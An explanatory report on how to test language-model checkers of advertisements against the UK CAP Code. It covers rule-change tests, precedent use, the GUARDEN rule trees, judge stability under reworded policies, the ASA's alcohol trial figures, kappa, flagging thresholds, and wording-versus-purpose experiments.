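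A more direct test is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes with it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with categories for political texts by swapping the definitions among the labels, so that "march", for instance, might carry the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B used the labels' original meanings 56% of the time and the new definitions 11% of the time. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) made two small models use the original meanings more often on all three datasets, even as their ordinary accuracy improved. A checker trained on old rulings could likewise keep applying the old rule after CAP changes it.

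Swapping definitions is an artificial test, because a sensible reader might take the swap for a mistake. An advertising tester can make a more natural change, such as lowering the limit on under-18s in an audience from 25% to 10%, and then check that the verdict changes for an audience with 15%. Removing the rule's heading and number is also worthwhile, because they may lead the model to draw on cases from its training. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) and *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describe a similar check that replaces category names with meaningless labels.

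### Past rulings as examples

Examples can convey what a rule's text leaves open, such as how much the word "only" changes the meaning of a calorie count. *Case as Judge* (2026), on moderating online content, argues that models guided by rules can give different verdicts on the same borderline post. It also argues that a system that looks up similar past cases can adapt to a new policy when its operators edit the case library. In advertising, operators would have to relabel or remove old rulings whenever the Code changed.

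The benefit of adding past cases varies. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that precedents helped most on a hate speech dataset and less on a test of online communities' own rules. Mishra and colleagues found that adding the most similar labelled examples to the written definitions raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence in Pakistan, and from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos. Randomly chosen examples made the results worse.

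Most of that gain didn't require a language model. Giving each text the most common label among its nearest examples recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks where examples had helped substantially. The model may therefore have been copying the labels of the nearest examples. Anyone testing a checker with past rulings should run the same vote for comparison.

Copying would be especially misleading with the ASA's rulings because so few of them clear an advertisement. If a tester drew three of the formal decisions from 2025 at random, all three would be breaches about 74% of the time. With almost no cleared advertisements among its examples, the checker could flag too many. The tester can correct for this by including cleared cases and the acceptable phrases in CAP's guidance.

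The examples must also leave out the case under test and any ruling published after it. For "Gentle on the Waistline", it makes sense to run the test both with and without the Prime Time Lager ruling, to see whether the model can use a close precedent and whether it can decide the case correctly without one. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) offers another safeguard, a prompt that makes the model decide whether each past decision is relevant to the new case.

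### Breaking a rule into conditions

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built a system called GUARDEN that compiles a written rule into a tree of conditions and checks images against it. It works in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, splits the rule into smaller parts and joins them with "and", "or" or "not".
2. A verifier, also a language model, scores the split, explains any faults and says whether the part is already simple enough to check.
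3. The first model tries again with this feedback until the score reaches its maximum or stops improving. The system keeps the best attempt.
4. The process repeats for each part until every branch ends in a simple condition, either about the state of one object or about how two objects relate.
5. For each image, a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, picks out the objects and relations that the conditions mention. Image tools locate the objects and read any text, and the system marks each condition true or false.
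6. Ordinary program code combines the answers into a verdict.

The first four steps happen only once per rule. Kim and colleagues illustrate them with CAP's rule on gambling advertisements that appeal to children, which changed in October 2022. In the tree for the old rule, an advertisement is in breach if its characters, its text or the advertisement as a whole appeals more to under-18s than to adults. In the new tree, it is in breach if any of these appeals strongly to under-18s, regardless of its appeal to adults, unless the advertiser has taken steps to reduce the risk. An online casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot correctly passes under the old tree and fails under the new one.

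The decision tree makes a change in the rule easy to see and to apply without retraining the model. But it doesn't settle what counts as a "strong" appeal, so somebody still has to judge that. An image is also unlikely to show what precautions the advertiser took.

On the advertising part of SafetyVisionBench, Gemma's F1 rose from 57.1 out of 100 when given the rules directly to 74.9 with GUARDEN. The comparison is slightly uneven because the larger GPT-5.4 wrote GUARDEN's trees. That doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, since GPT-5.4 scored only 61.3 when prompted directly. Gemini 3.0 Pro, however, reached 70.3 without a tree.

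The tree alone wasn't enough either. When the researchers kept it but had Gemma judge each condition from the raw image, the average F1 fell to 53.4, slightly below direct prompting. A rival method that turned each rule into a flat list of preconditions scored 44.2. A tester who only rewrites a rule as a questionnaire shouldn't expect GUARDEN's improvement.

Writing the conditions also introduces errors. In an audit by three language models, 86% of the errors found in the advertising trees were vague conditions, with words such as "large" or "many". Missing conditions were rarer, but adding one to the tree for rule 2.3, on advertisements that hide their commercial purpose, raised its F1 from 1.3 to 100. For rule 18.1, on socially responsible alcohol advertising, the original tree listed too few signs of irresponsible drinking, and a broader version raised F1 from 30.8 to 97.3. But no such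 list can be complete, so the checker could still miss an advertisement that encouraged irresponsible drinking in a new way.

Exceptions need careful wording. A tester might write the alcohol rule as "a breach if the advertisement implies a health benefit, unless it gives facts about the contents". An advertisement with both a slimming claim and a calorie count would then pass, even though the calorie count does not excuse the claim.

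Kim and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that GUARDEN can only deduce verdicts from explicit rules and can't reason by analogy from past cases. For example, it can't infer that "Gentle on the Waistline" is a breach because "easy on the waist" was. Adding a tool that retrieved past cases raised the advertising score from 74.9 to 77.3, but GUARDEN's own results varied by more than that between runs.

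### Rewording the rule and repeating the question

Whichever form the tester chooses, the exact wording may affect the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this by giving models a six-point safety policy and a record of the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for a user). The models then judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

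The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning by altering the grammar, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers also reran the original prompt and subtracted the rate at which its verdicts changed from the rate for the rewrites. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

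| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Extra changes, all same-meaning rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

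Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to what the policy required. Their response to meaningless rewrites was several times smaller by Weng and colleagues' own figures, although the paper describes the two responses as comparable in strength. Even so, a checker has a serious problem if moving an exception changes 9% of its verdicts.

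GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on identical reruns. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of its changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning. But randomness probably explains most of these changes, given how often verdicts changed on identical reruns.

The judges' ranking also changed with the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the first policy and the most affected under a second. A tester should therefore use the CAP Code itself rather than rely on a model's stability under other policies. The alcohol rule is a good one to test because it mentions the permitted facts before the ban, and the tester can swap their order. The order of the rules may matter too, since *Codebook LLMs* (2024) found that every model it tested was sensitive to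 the order of categories in the instructions.

Models can give different answers to the same hard question even when the wording doesn't change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 questions from US appeals in which one judge had dissented and asked each model every question 20 times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently. A single well-argued answer therefore doesn't show that a model would reach the same verdict again. These models are now old and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't carry over to a current checker on routine advertisements.

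Changing the question can have a larger effect. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios and nine versions of the question. The models had to judge how ordinary people would understand the policy's words, as the ASA does when it considers how consumers will understand a phrase. All nine versions produced the same answer in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

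That figure overstates the problem for a practical checker. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some of the questions were confusing, such as one asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Even so, a tester should ask both "Does this advertisement break the rule?" and "Does this advertisement comply with the rule?" and check that the answers are consistent.

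### A check of the model's reasons

A model's stated reasons may have had little influence on its verdict. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, trained a model to check users' messages to AI systems against policies it hadn't seen before. Its F1 was 88.2 with written reasoning and 86.6 without, so the reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy. A tester can find out whether a checker's reasons matter by changing what they refer to:

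1. **Ask for reasons in a fixed form.** The model should name the provision, quote the words or describe the image that breaks it, say what consumers would understand, and mention any exception it considered. It should list every ground for its verdict.
2. **Check the quotations.** A simple program can confirm that the provision exists in the version of the Code supplied and that the quoted words appear in the advertisement. This catches invented citations and quotations.
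3. **Change the advertisement.** If the only ground is "Gentle on the Waistline", replace it with "Gentle on the Wallet". The model should now clear the advertisement. Then restore the phrase and change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the can, which should leave the verdict as it was.
4. **Change the rule.** Give the model an invented rule that allows weight-control claims, and remove any other provision that would still forbid them. The verdict should change. Then restore the real rule and reverse the order of the ban and the permitted facts, which should have no effect.
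5. **Repeat every version.** Run the original and each altered version several times. If 6% of verdicts change on identical reruns and 9% change when the exception moves, the rewording accounts for only about three percentage points.
6. **Have people mark a sample.** Two people with legal training should independently apply the Dutch study's seven error categories and compare the model's grounds with those in the ruling. They should practise on a few cases first, given how often the Dutch markers disagreed.

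The third step needs careful scoring because the model may still condemn the altered advertisement for a problem it left out the first time, such as a picture of someone on the bathroom scales. In that case, its first explanation was incomplete, but the verdict may have been right both times.

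## Measuring how often the model agrees with the regulator

The most direct evidence on how well a model checker works comes from the ASA's alcohol trial, whose results the regulator released in October 2025. The ASA's specialists agreed with about 40% of the model's flags, and the model caught about 65% of the advertisements that had a possible problem. The overall agreement rate was probably around 95%, but a checker that approved every advertisement would have agreed with the specialists more often.

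### The alcohol trial

The ASA had already used AI to look for particular problems in advertisements, but this was its first attempt to check them against a whole section of the CAP Code. Its monitoring system collected nearly 6,000 paid-for advertisements that people in the UK saw on social media, search engines and websites over a month in early 2025. Some were for alcohol-free drinks, venues and events. The ASA describes the model only as state-of-the-art. The model's instructions included the alcohol rules, past rulings and the specialists' principles.

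Specialists reviewed the model's flags and also checked a sample of the advertisements it had not flagged, because they could not otherwise estimate what it had missed. The model's precision was 40%, meaning that three in every five flags were false alarms. The ASA was satisfied with this because its reviewers were "seeing value in nearly half of what the model flags", though it acknowledged that the model tended to flag too much.

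For drinks above 0.5% alcohol, the ASA estimated that 96% of advertisements very likely complied, 2% very likely did not and 2% were borderline, each plus or minus one percentage point. It counted 101 advertisements as likely breaches. The ASA and CAP annual report later gave the borderline share as 1%.

Advertisements for alcohol-free drinks did far worse, with about 48% having a possible problem, almost always a missing or unclear statement of alcoholic strength. The ASA's summary applies the 96% figure to the whole sample, but that can only be right if alcohol-free advertisements were a small part of it. If they had made up a tenth, their problems alone would have affected 4.8% of the sample, more than the 4% that the figure allows.

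The ASA gives one precision and one recall figure for the whole trial, not for each type of breach. A missing strength statement is relatively easy for a model to spot. If many of the correct flags were for missing strength statements, the model may have caught well under 65% of the subtler breaches.

Consistent with this, the ASA reports "very strong results on more definitive Code rules" and weaker ones where a rule needs context or subjective judgement, though it gives no score for any individual rule. The most common likely breach was encouraging irresponsible drinking, mainly in advertisements for venues, for example those promoting events with unlimited alcohol. Borderline cases were often about whether an advertisement implied that alcohol was essential to a good time or led to social or sexual success. One mock-up combines the phrase "The night of your life", flying underwear and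 a cartoon animal. The model flagged all three, and the specialists thought the advertisement needed further investigation.

The model and the specialists can agree that an ad should be flagged without agreeing on why. Another mock-up, aimed at students, reads "Get Pounded on Smirnoff". The model flagged it for encouraging heavy drinking, and also because targeting students might appeal to under-18s, even though the event was for over-18s only. The specialists agreed with the flag. The ASA presents the case as an example of irresponsible drinking, but doesn't say whether the specialists accepted the second reason. Scoring each rule separately would have shown whether they did.

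### Why 94.7% agreement can be a poor result

The following illustrative example applies the ASA's precision and recall to 6,000 advertisements and assumes that 240 of them, or 4%, have a problem. The 4% figure is the combined share of likely breaches and borderline cases among the advertisements for alcoholic drinks.

With a recall of 65%, the model catches 156 of the 240. Those 156 are 40% of everything it flags (its precision), so it flags 390 in total.

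| | Specialists see a problem | Specialists see no problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 156 | 234 | 390 |
| Model does not flag | 84 | 5,526 | 5,610 |
| Total | 240 | 5,760 | 6,000 |

The model and the specialists agree on 5,682 of the 6,000 advertisements, or 94.7%. Both found problems in 156 and both cleared 5,526. A checker that cleared every advertisement would find no problems, yet it would agree with the specialists on 5,760, or 96%.

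Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The model flags 6.5% of advertisements and the specialists see a problem in 4%. If both made their decisions at random at those rates, they would both find a problem in 0.065 × 0.04 = 0.26% of cases and both find none in 0.935 × 0.96 = 89.76%. Agreement by chance is therefore 90.02%, and the calculation is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

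kappa = (0.947 − 0.9002) ÷ (1 − 0.9002) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0.47 means the model achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance, which describes its performance more fairly than the 94.7% agreement rate. Anyone offered a checker with "95% agreement" needs to know what score it would have got by clearing every advertisement in the same sample.

Kappa gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, though regulators rarely consider them equally bad. A tester should therefore also report precision and recall, which separate the two kinds of error, preferably with the full table of counts.

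### How firm the trial's figures are

Recall is the less certain of the two estimates because it depends on how many problems the specialists found among the unflagged advertisements, where problems are rare. In the illustrative table, only 84 of 5,610 unflagged advertisements (1.5%) have a problem.

The ASA's text doesn't give the size of the sample its specialists checked. If it was 300, they would expect to find four or five problems, but chance could easily give them as few as two or as many as eight. Two would suggest that the model had missed about 37 advertisements, for a recall of 81%, while eight would suggest about 150 misses and a recall of 51%. A tester can narrow this range by checking more unflagged advertisements, especially those the model rated just below the threshold for flagging, where most of the misses are likely to be. The tester would then need to adjust the estimate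 for the uneven sampling.

The precision figure may also be too high because the specialists knew that the model had flagged the advertisements they were reviewing. According to an ASA briefing note, experts normally also see an explanation of the possible issue, and a plausible explanation could persuade them to agree in a doubtful case. A better test would mix flagged and unflagged advertisements and hide the model's verdict until the specialists had given theirs.

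The specialists were also looking for "possible breaches", a lower standard than an upheld ruling. On the illustrative numbers, even if the model had flagged all 101 likely breaches, they would make up only 26% of its 390 flags. Its other correct flags would be borderline cases.

The ASA's staff, not its Council, gave the verdicts in the trial, so the trial measured how well the model predicted the staff's opinion. ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* puts the average cost of a formal investigation at £1,227, so getting the Council's opinion on the 156 correct flags in the example this way would cost about £190,000. It would be cheaper to ask the Council, or some of its members, for quick verdicts on a small random sample and compare them with the staff's.

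### The same checker on other kinds of advertisement

Precision depends heavily on the share of problem advertisements, which varies widely across the market. The ASA's *Snapshot report environmental claims in travel agent ads* found that 67% of advertisements making environmental claims were likely to break the rules. By contrast, after rulings against several airlines' environmental claims in 2023, the ASA monitored about 140,000 advertisements and found five that were clearly in breach.

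The next table is also illustrative. It assumes a checker catches 65% of problem advertisements and wrongly flags 4.1% of acceptable ones, as in the alcohol example. Only the share of problem advertisements changes.

| Advertisements | Share with a problem | Precision | Raw agreement | Agreement if everything is cleared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents' environmental claims | 67% | 97% | 75% | 33% | 0.52 |
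| Alcohol-free drinks | 48% | 94% | 81% | 52% | 0.62 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 4% | 40% | 95% | 96% | 0.47 |
| Follow-up to the airline rulings | 0.004% | 0.06% | 96% | Over 99.99% | 0.001 |

Raw agreement is highest in the bottom row, where the checker is nearly useless because it would raise about 5,700 false alarms to find three breaches. Agreement is lowest for the travel agents, where almost every flag would be correct. Kappa also changes with the share of problem advertisements, so kappas from different samples shouldn't be compared directly.

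A real checker's error rates would differ across these groups, because an unsupported "eco-friendly" is easier to find than a hint that drinking makes people attractive. Still, the table shows why it helps to find the relevant claims before asking a model to judge compliance. Only 319 of the 362,000 travel agents' advertisements made an environmental claim. If only those could break the environmental rules, likely breaches made up about 0.06% of the full collection but 67% of the 319.

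### Eight models on SafetyVisionBench

The ASA tested one model. The best available source for comparing several is the advertising part of SafetyVisionBench, which Kim and colleagues created to test their GUARDEN system. They wrote up 126 cases from ASA rulings and used two Google image generators, Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, to produce ten pictures of each breach. They labelled each picture with the rules listed as broken in the ruling.

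To create compliant cases, the researchers edited the pictures to remove the breach while keeping the rest of the scene much the same. They could delete a forbidden element, add a missing one, swap an offending object for a similar, acceptable one, or reverse a detail such as its position. They then checked the pictures by hand. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers food hygiene, building sites and social media, their agreement was 97.2% on whether a picture showed the case correctly but 75.8% on whether it looked plausible.

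Eight models then judged the advertising pictures with the rules in their instructions. The scores are out of 100 and average three runs.

| Model | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.5 | 60.9 |
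| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.8 | 44.6 |

The choice of model matters. Given the same rules, Gemini 3.0 Pro found nearly all the violations, while GPT-5.4 mini found little more than a third. The F1 scores are much closer together, with six of the eight between 59 and 67.

Readers can't calculate each model's precision from the two columns, because Kim and colleagues calculated recall over violations and F1 over cases, and a single advertisement can contain several violations. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether Gemini 3.0 Pro achieved its high recall by flagging too much.

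The benchmark's scores also can't be compared with those from the alcohol trial. The ASA's precision and recall correspond to an F1 of about 50, compared with 70.3 on the benchmark, but breaches were rare in the ASA's sample, whereas about 24,000 of the benchmark's 34,000 cases across all four subjects are violations.

Some features of the benchmark probably make it easier than real monitoring. The image generators worked from descriptions of the breach, so the offending detail may be more obvious than it was in the original advertisement. Google's models may also have an advantage with pictures from Google's generators. These models had the highest recall in three of the four subjects, but the study didn't test whether such an advantage was the reason.

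Other features make the test harder, or at least less informative. About 45% of the advertising labels concern misleading claims, comparisons, prices or missing qualifications, and many of these cases depend on evidence that a picture can't show. Alcohol accounts for only 129 of the 2,953 labels, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models apply the rules in the ASA's trial.

### The missing test on cleared advertisements

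SafetyVisionBench's compliant pictures differ from the advertisements that the ASA investigates and clears. Removing "Gentle on the Waistline" from a beer advertisement would make it compliant because nothing suspicious would remain. An advertisement that the ASA clears usually still contains the suspicious material, which the regulator has judged acceptable.

Two decisions from 2025 show the difference. According to ASA and CAP, the ASA didn't uphold complaints about a Shell UK advertisement that mentioned the company's lower-carbon projects, because the advertisement balanced these references with clear context about continued investment in oil and gas. It also cleared a Barclays advertisement because the bank was plainly offering advice to businesses and made no claim about its own carbon footprint. A checker that flagged any green language from an oil company or a bank would get both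 cases wrong, but it could still do well on altered pictures with the green language removed.

No published study appears to have tested current language models on both the upheld and the not-upheld rulings of an advertising regulator. This is a large gap because those rulings are the closest thing to an official set of correct answers, and the not-upheld rulings are most likely to reveal when a model labels anything suspicious a breach.

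Such a study would cost little to run, but it would have few cleared cases to work with. If a checker agreed with the regulator on 24 of the 30 cleared cases from 2025, it would score 80%, but its true rate could plausibly lie between 63% and 90%. Five years of rulings at the same pace would supply about 150 cleared cases and narrow the range to roughly 73% to 86%. Most of those rulings would be old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, so researchers would have to check for memorized verdicts.

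The study should separately report the share of upheld cases in which the model finds a breach and the share of not-upheld cases in which it finds none. A model that always found a breach would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, but a single accuracy figure would hide this.

### Sixty million advertisements a year

The alcohol trial used a small part of the ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system. The system collects online advertisements and uses AI models to pick out those that are relevant to a topic or likely to have a particular problem. Each week, it sends experts a list of the advertisements most likely to interest them. The experts decide whether to act, and the ASA feeds what they learn back into the system.

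The system processed 28 million advertisements in 2024, which the ASA briefing note describes as ten times the 2023 figure. The same note gives a target of 50 million a year by the end of 2025. The system processed 22 million between January and June 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Mid year report 2025* (2025), and 59.6 million over the full year, according to the ASA performance report. The annual report rounds this to "nearly 60 million", while the ASA website gives "more than 60 million".

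These totals include "potential ads", and no language model compared 60 million advertisements with the whole Code. If one had, at the 4.1% false-alarm rate from the alcohol example, it would have produced about 2.4 million false alarms, or more than 46,000 a week. Filtering by topic makes human review possible. In 2025, the ASA identified the advertisements behind 68 of its 298 formal rulings, or 23%, through its data science work.

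The ASA has since extended full-section checks to gambling. The ASA's *All eyes on the World Cup* (2026) describes a newer model that identifies possible issues and then searches for relevant past decisions. Each month, it checks more than 10,000 paid advertisements from licensed operators against all the gambling rules. By the tournament, the ASA had acted that year on 17 gambling advertisements that its AI systems had found.

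The ASA says its tools have become more accurate, which is plausible given how much language models have improved since the alcohol trial. But it gives no precision or recall for the gambling checks. A total of 17 could mean that nearly all gambling advertisements comply or that the model misses most of those that don't. Checking a random sample of unflagged advertisements would help show which is true, as it did in the alcohol trial. The regulator's second large study of this kind, a 2026 report on environmental claims in 7.7 million advertisements, doesn't show how accurately the model judges compliance either, because the ASA measured how common the claims were, not whether they complied.

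### Choosing when to flag

Most checkers can score how likely an advertisement is to break the rules, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the advertisement is flagged. A lower threshold catches more breaches but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

When a person reviews every flag, a false alarm costs only the reviewer's time. It makes sense to flag an advertisement if:

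probability of a breach × cost of missing a breach > cost of one review

If missing a breach is as bad as ten unnecessary reviews, the operator should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being a breach. This policy would be sensible even if most of the flags turned out to be wrong.

The ASA's accounts give a rough idea of what a review costs. In 2025, the ASA spent an average of £62 on each complaint case it closed without further investigation. At that price, reviewing the 390 flags in the alcohol example would cost about £24,000, or £155 for each problem found. Reviewing a flagged advertisement is probably cheaper, since nobody has to correspond with a complainant. Missing a problem is harder to value in pounds, because the damage depends on how many people see the advertisement and how much it harms them.

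An invented example shows how the best threshold changes. The middle row uses the alcohol figures, and the other two rows show what the same model might do at a stricter or a looser setting. The last three columns add the number of reviews to the misses, with each miss counted as a set number of reviews.

| Setting | Flags | Problems found | Problems missed | Total if a miss costs 3 reviews | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 30 |
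|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 | 100 | 140 | 570 | 1,550 | 4,350 |
| Middle | 390 | 156 | 84 | 642 | 1,230 | 2,910 |
| Loose | 1,200 | 204 | 36 | 1,308 | 1,560 | 2,280 |

Each setting has the lowest figure in one of the three columns. The strict setting has the highest precision, at 67%, but it is a poor choice if misses are serious.

The table also shows why average precision is a poor guide to setting the threshold. At the loose setting, 17% of flags are correct, or about one in six. But moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 810 reviews and finds only 48 more problems, so each extra problem takes about 17 reviews. The ASA's argument that a precision of 40% justifies its reviewers' time is reasonable for the trial as a whole. But to decide whether to flag more or fewer advertisements, the ASA would need to know how often the flags closest to the threshold were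 correct.

This approach relies on the scores being calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the advertisements the model rates as 10% likely to be breaches should be breaches. If the scores are not calibrated, the operator can still rank the advertisements by score and have reviewers work down the list until breaches become too rare to justify the time. Either way, the tester should choose the threshold on one set of advertisements and measure precision and recall on another, or the results will look better than they are. Similarly, the ASA plans to improve its instructions with feedback from its specialists, and once their corrections on the alcohol advertisements are in the prompt, those advertisements can no longer provide a fair test.

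The ASA deliberately set a cautious threshold in another project, a 2026 study of its age rules. The Code says that nobody who is or seems under 25 may play a significant role in an alcohol advertisement, and it has a similar rule for gambling. The ASA reviewed everyone the model flagged as possibly under 30, which left a five-year margin for error but led to more reviews of people in their late twenties. The experts rated 1.7% of the advertisements with faces as clear breaches and 7.8% as possible ones.

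A single threshold is unlikely to suit every rule in the Code. Missing an advertisement that appeals to children may do more harm than missing an unclear strength statement, so the threshold for appeal to children should be lower. The ASA is exploring a similar approach that weights results by likely harm, reach or impact.

The calculation changes if a model can block advertisements without human review. A false alarm then stops a lawful advertisement, which costs far more than a few minutes of a specialist's time. The model should block only when:

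probability of a breach > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 50% if blocking a lawful advertisement is as bad as letting a breach through, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. A threshold that works well for the ASA's weekly lists would therefore be far too low for a platform that removed advertisements automatically.

Even with human review, an operator has to keep checking some unflagged advertisements after the trial. If specialists see only what the model has flagged, their feedback will correct its false alarms but reveal none of its misses. Recall could then fall for years without anyone noticing, even as precision improved. Adding a few randomly chosen unflagged advertisements to each weekly list would let the operator detect the fall, provided the reviewers couldn't tell which ones they were.

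## Testing whether the model follows a rule's wording or its purpose

A model can score well on ordinary advertisements even if it reads the rules literally. Suppose the wording and purpose of the rules lead to the same verdict for 95 of every 100 advertisements. If the regulator always goes by the purpose, a model that follows only the wording still scores 95%, and the 5% it gets wrong are advertisements like BrewDog's post, where wording and purpose lead to different verdicts.

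Written reasons don't reliably show whether a decision followed a rule's wording or its purpose, even when people wrote them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a war-crimes appeal with either a likeable or an unlikeable defendant. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two versions, but the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character.

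Readers also disagree about what legal reasons show. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people with legal training classified 220 US Supreme Court opinions on 14 questions of legal philosophy, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.474. It is more informative to change a rule's wording and purpose separately and see which change affects the model's verdict than to interpret the model's reasons.

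### Four visitors to a restaurant

Imagine a restaurant that bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing its customers. Four people walk in:

| Visitor | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a noisy parrot | No | Yes |
| A man meeting a friend for lunch, with no animal | No | No |

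Almost everyone would say the unruly dog breaks the rule and the lunch doesn't. Someone who follows only the wording would turn away the guide dog and admit the parrot, while someone who follows only the purpose would do the reverse. The guide dog raises the same problem as Fuller's war memorial in the park, and the parrot the same problem as his man with the blanket and pillow.

This is a two-by-two design because it varies two factors, whether the rule's wording is broken and whether its purpose is threatened. Comparing the guide dog with the lunch shows how much the wording matters when the purpose isn't threatened, and comparing the parrot with the lunch shows how much the purpose matters when the wording isn't broken.

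### Thirteen models and 115 people

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan used this design in five experiments on 13 models. Flanagan and other colleagues had published the original cases in 2023, so they might have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore wrote a matching set of new cases, for example replacing a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot.

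The first experiment used answers from 115 people and 240 runs of each of four models. Of the 120 people recruited online, five were excluded because they gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks. The models' training data ended between August 2023 and May 2024, before the new cases were online. Each participant or model run judged either the old or the new cases, rating on a scale from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in the case had broken the rule. The cases covered four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals.

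The table gives the effects in points on that scale. A wording effect of 3 means that ratings averaged three points higher when somebody had broken the rule's wording. The ranges run from the least affected model to the most affected.

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Wording, four models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

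The models responded to both a rule's wording and its purpose, and on the new cases the two effects were of similar size. This is good evidence that models don't read rules only literally. It is also evidence against word-for-word recall, because the models had not seen the new cases.

People and models both gave the wording less weight in the new cases. This surprised Nunes and colleagues, who had written the two sets of cases to be equivalent. They argue that the models must have responded to the same subtle difference between the sets as the people did. But the shift among people was only 0.3 points, so the shared shift supports their view less strongly than the main result does.

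These results may not carry over to advertising, for two reasons. First, the new cases closely resemble the old ones, and people were arguing about guide dogs and "no dogs" signs long before 2023, so the models may have learned the usual answer to this type of puzzle. Second, each case included a sentence explaining what the rule was for. Individual rules in the CAP Code seldom come with such a clear explanation, so an advertising checker often has to work out the purpose itself.

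The second experiment used four newer, smaller models, among them GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with four versions of the instructions and a reversed rating scale. Wording and purpose both affected the ratings in every version, but wording had a larger effect (1.75 to 2.72, compared with 0.80 to 1.19 for purpose). The models' average ratings correlated closely with people's, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a low of 0.78. The new cases were online by then, so the models may have memorized them.

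A high correlation means a model ranks the cases much as people do, but a checker has to decide which ones are breaches. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reviews experiments on the ordinary meaning of legal terms and reports that leading models match people to some degree but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. A tester should therefore compare the model's verdicts with people's, as well as its ratings.

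The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of people's ratings of the same case was 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. The other two models had standard deviations of about 0.70, which did not differ significantly from people's. Nunes and colleagues had already adjusted each model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to match the spread of human answers as closely as they could. So a checker giving the same verdict 50 times is poor evidence that 12 members of the ASA Council would be unanimous.

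### Time pressure and reasoning effort

In two further experiments, the models were told either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. In Flanagan's earlier work, people had relied more on a rule's purpose when hurried. Among hurried people, breaking the rule's wording raised the share who found a breach by 48 percentage points, and defeating its purpose raised it by 39. Among people who answered after a delay, the effects were 66 and 24 points.

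The instruction didn't change how much time the models had, since each produced only a short answer either way. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model that understood rules would ignore the instruction, while one repeating memorized results would copy the human pattern. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it. The other six models changed their answers, two in the same way as people and four in ways that matched people only partly or not at all.

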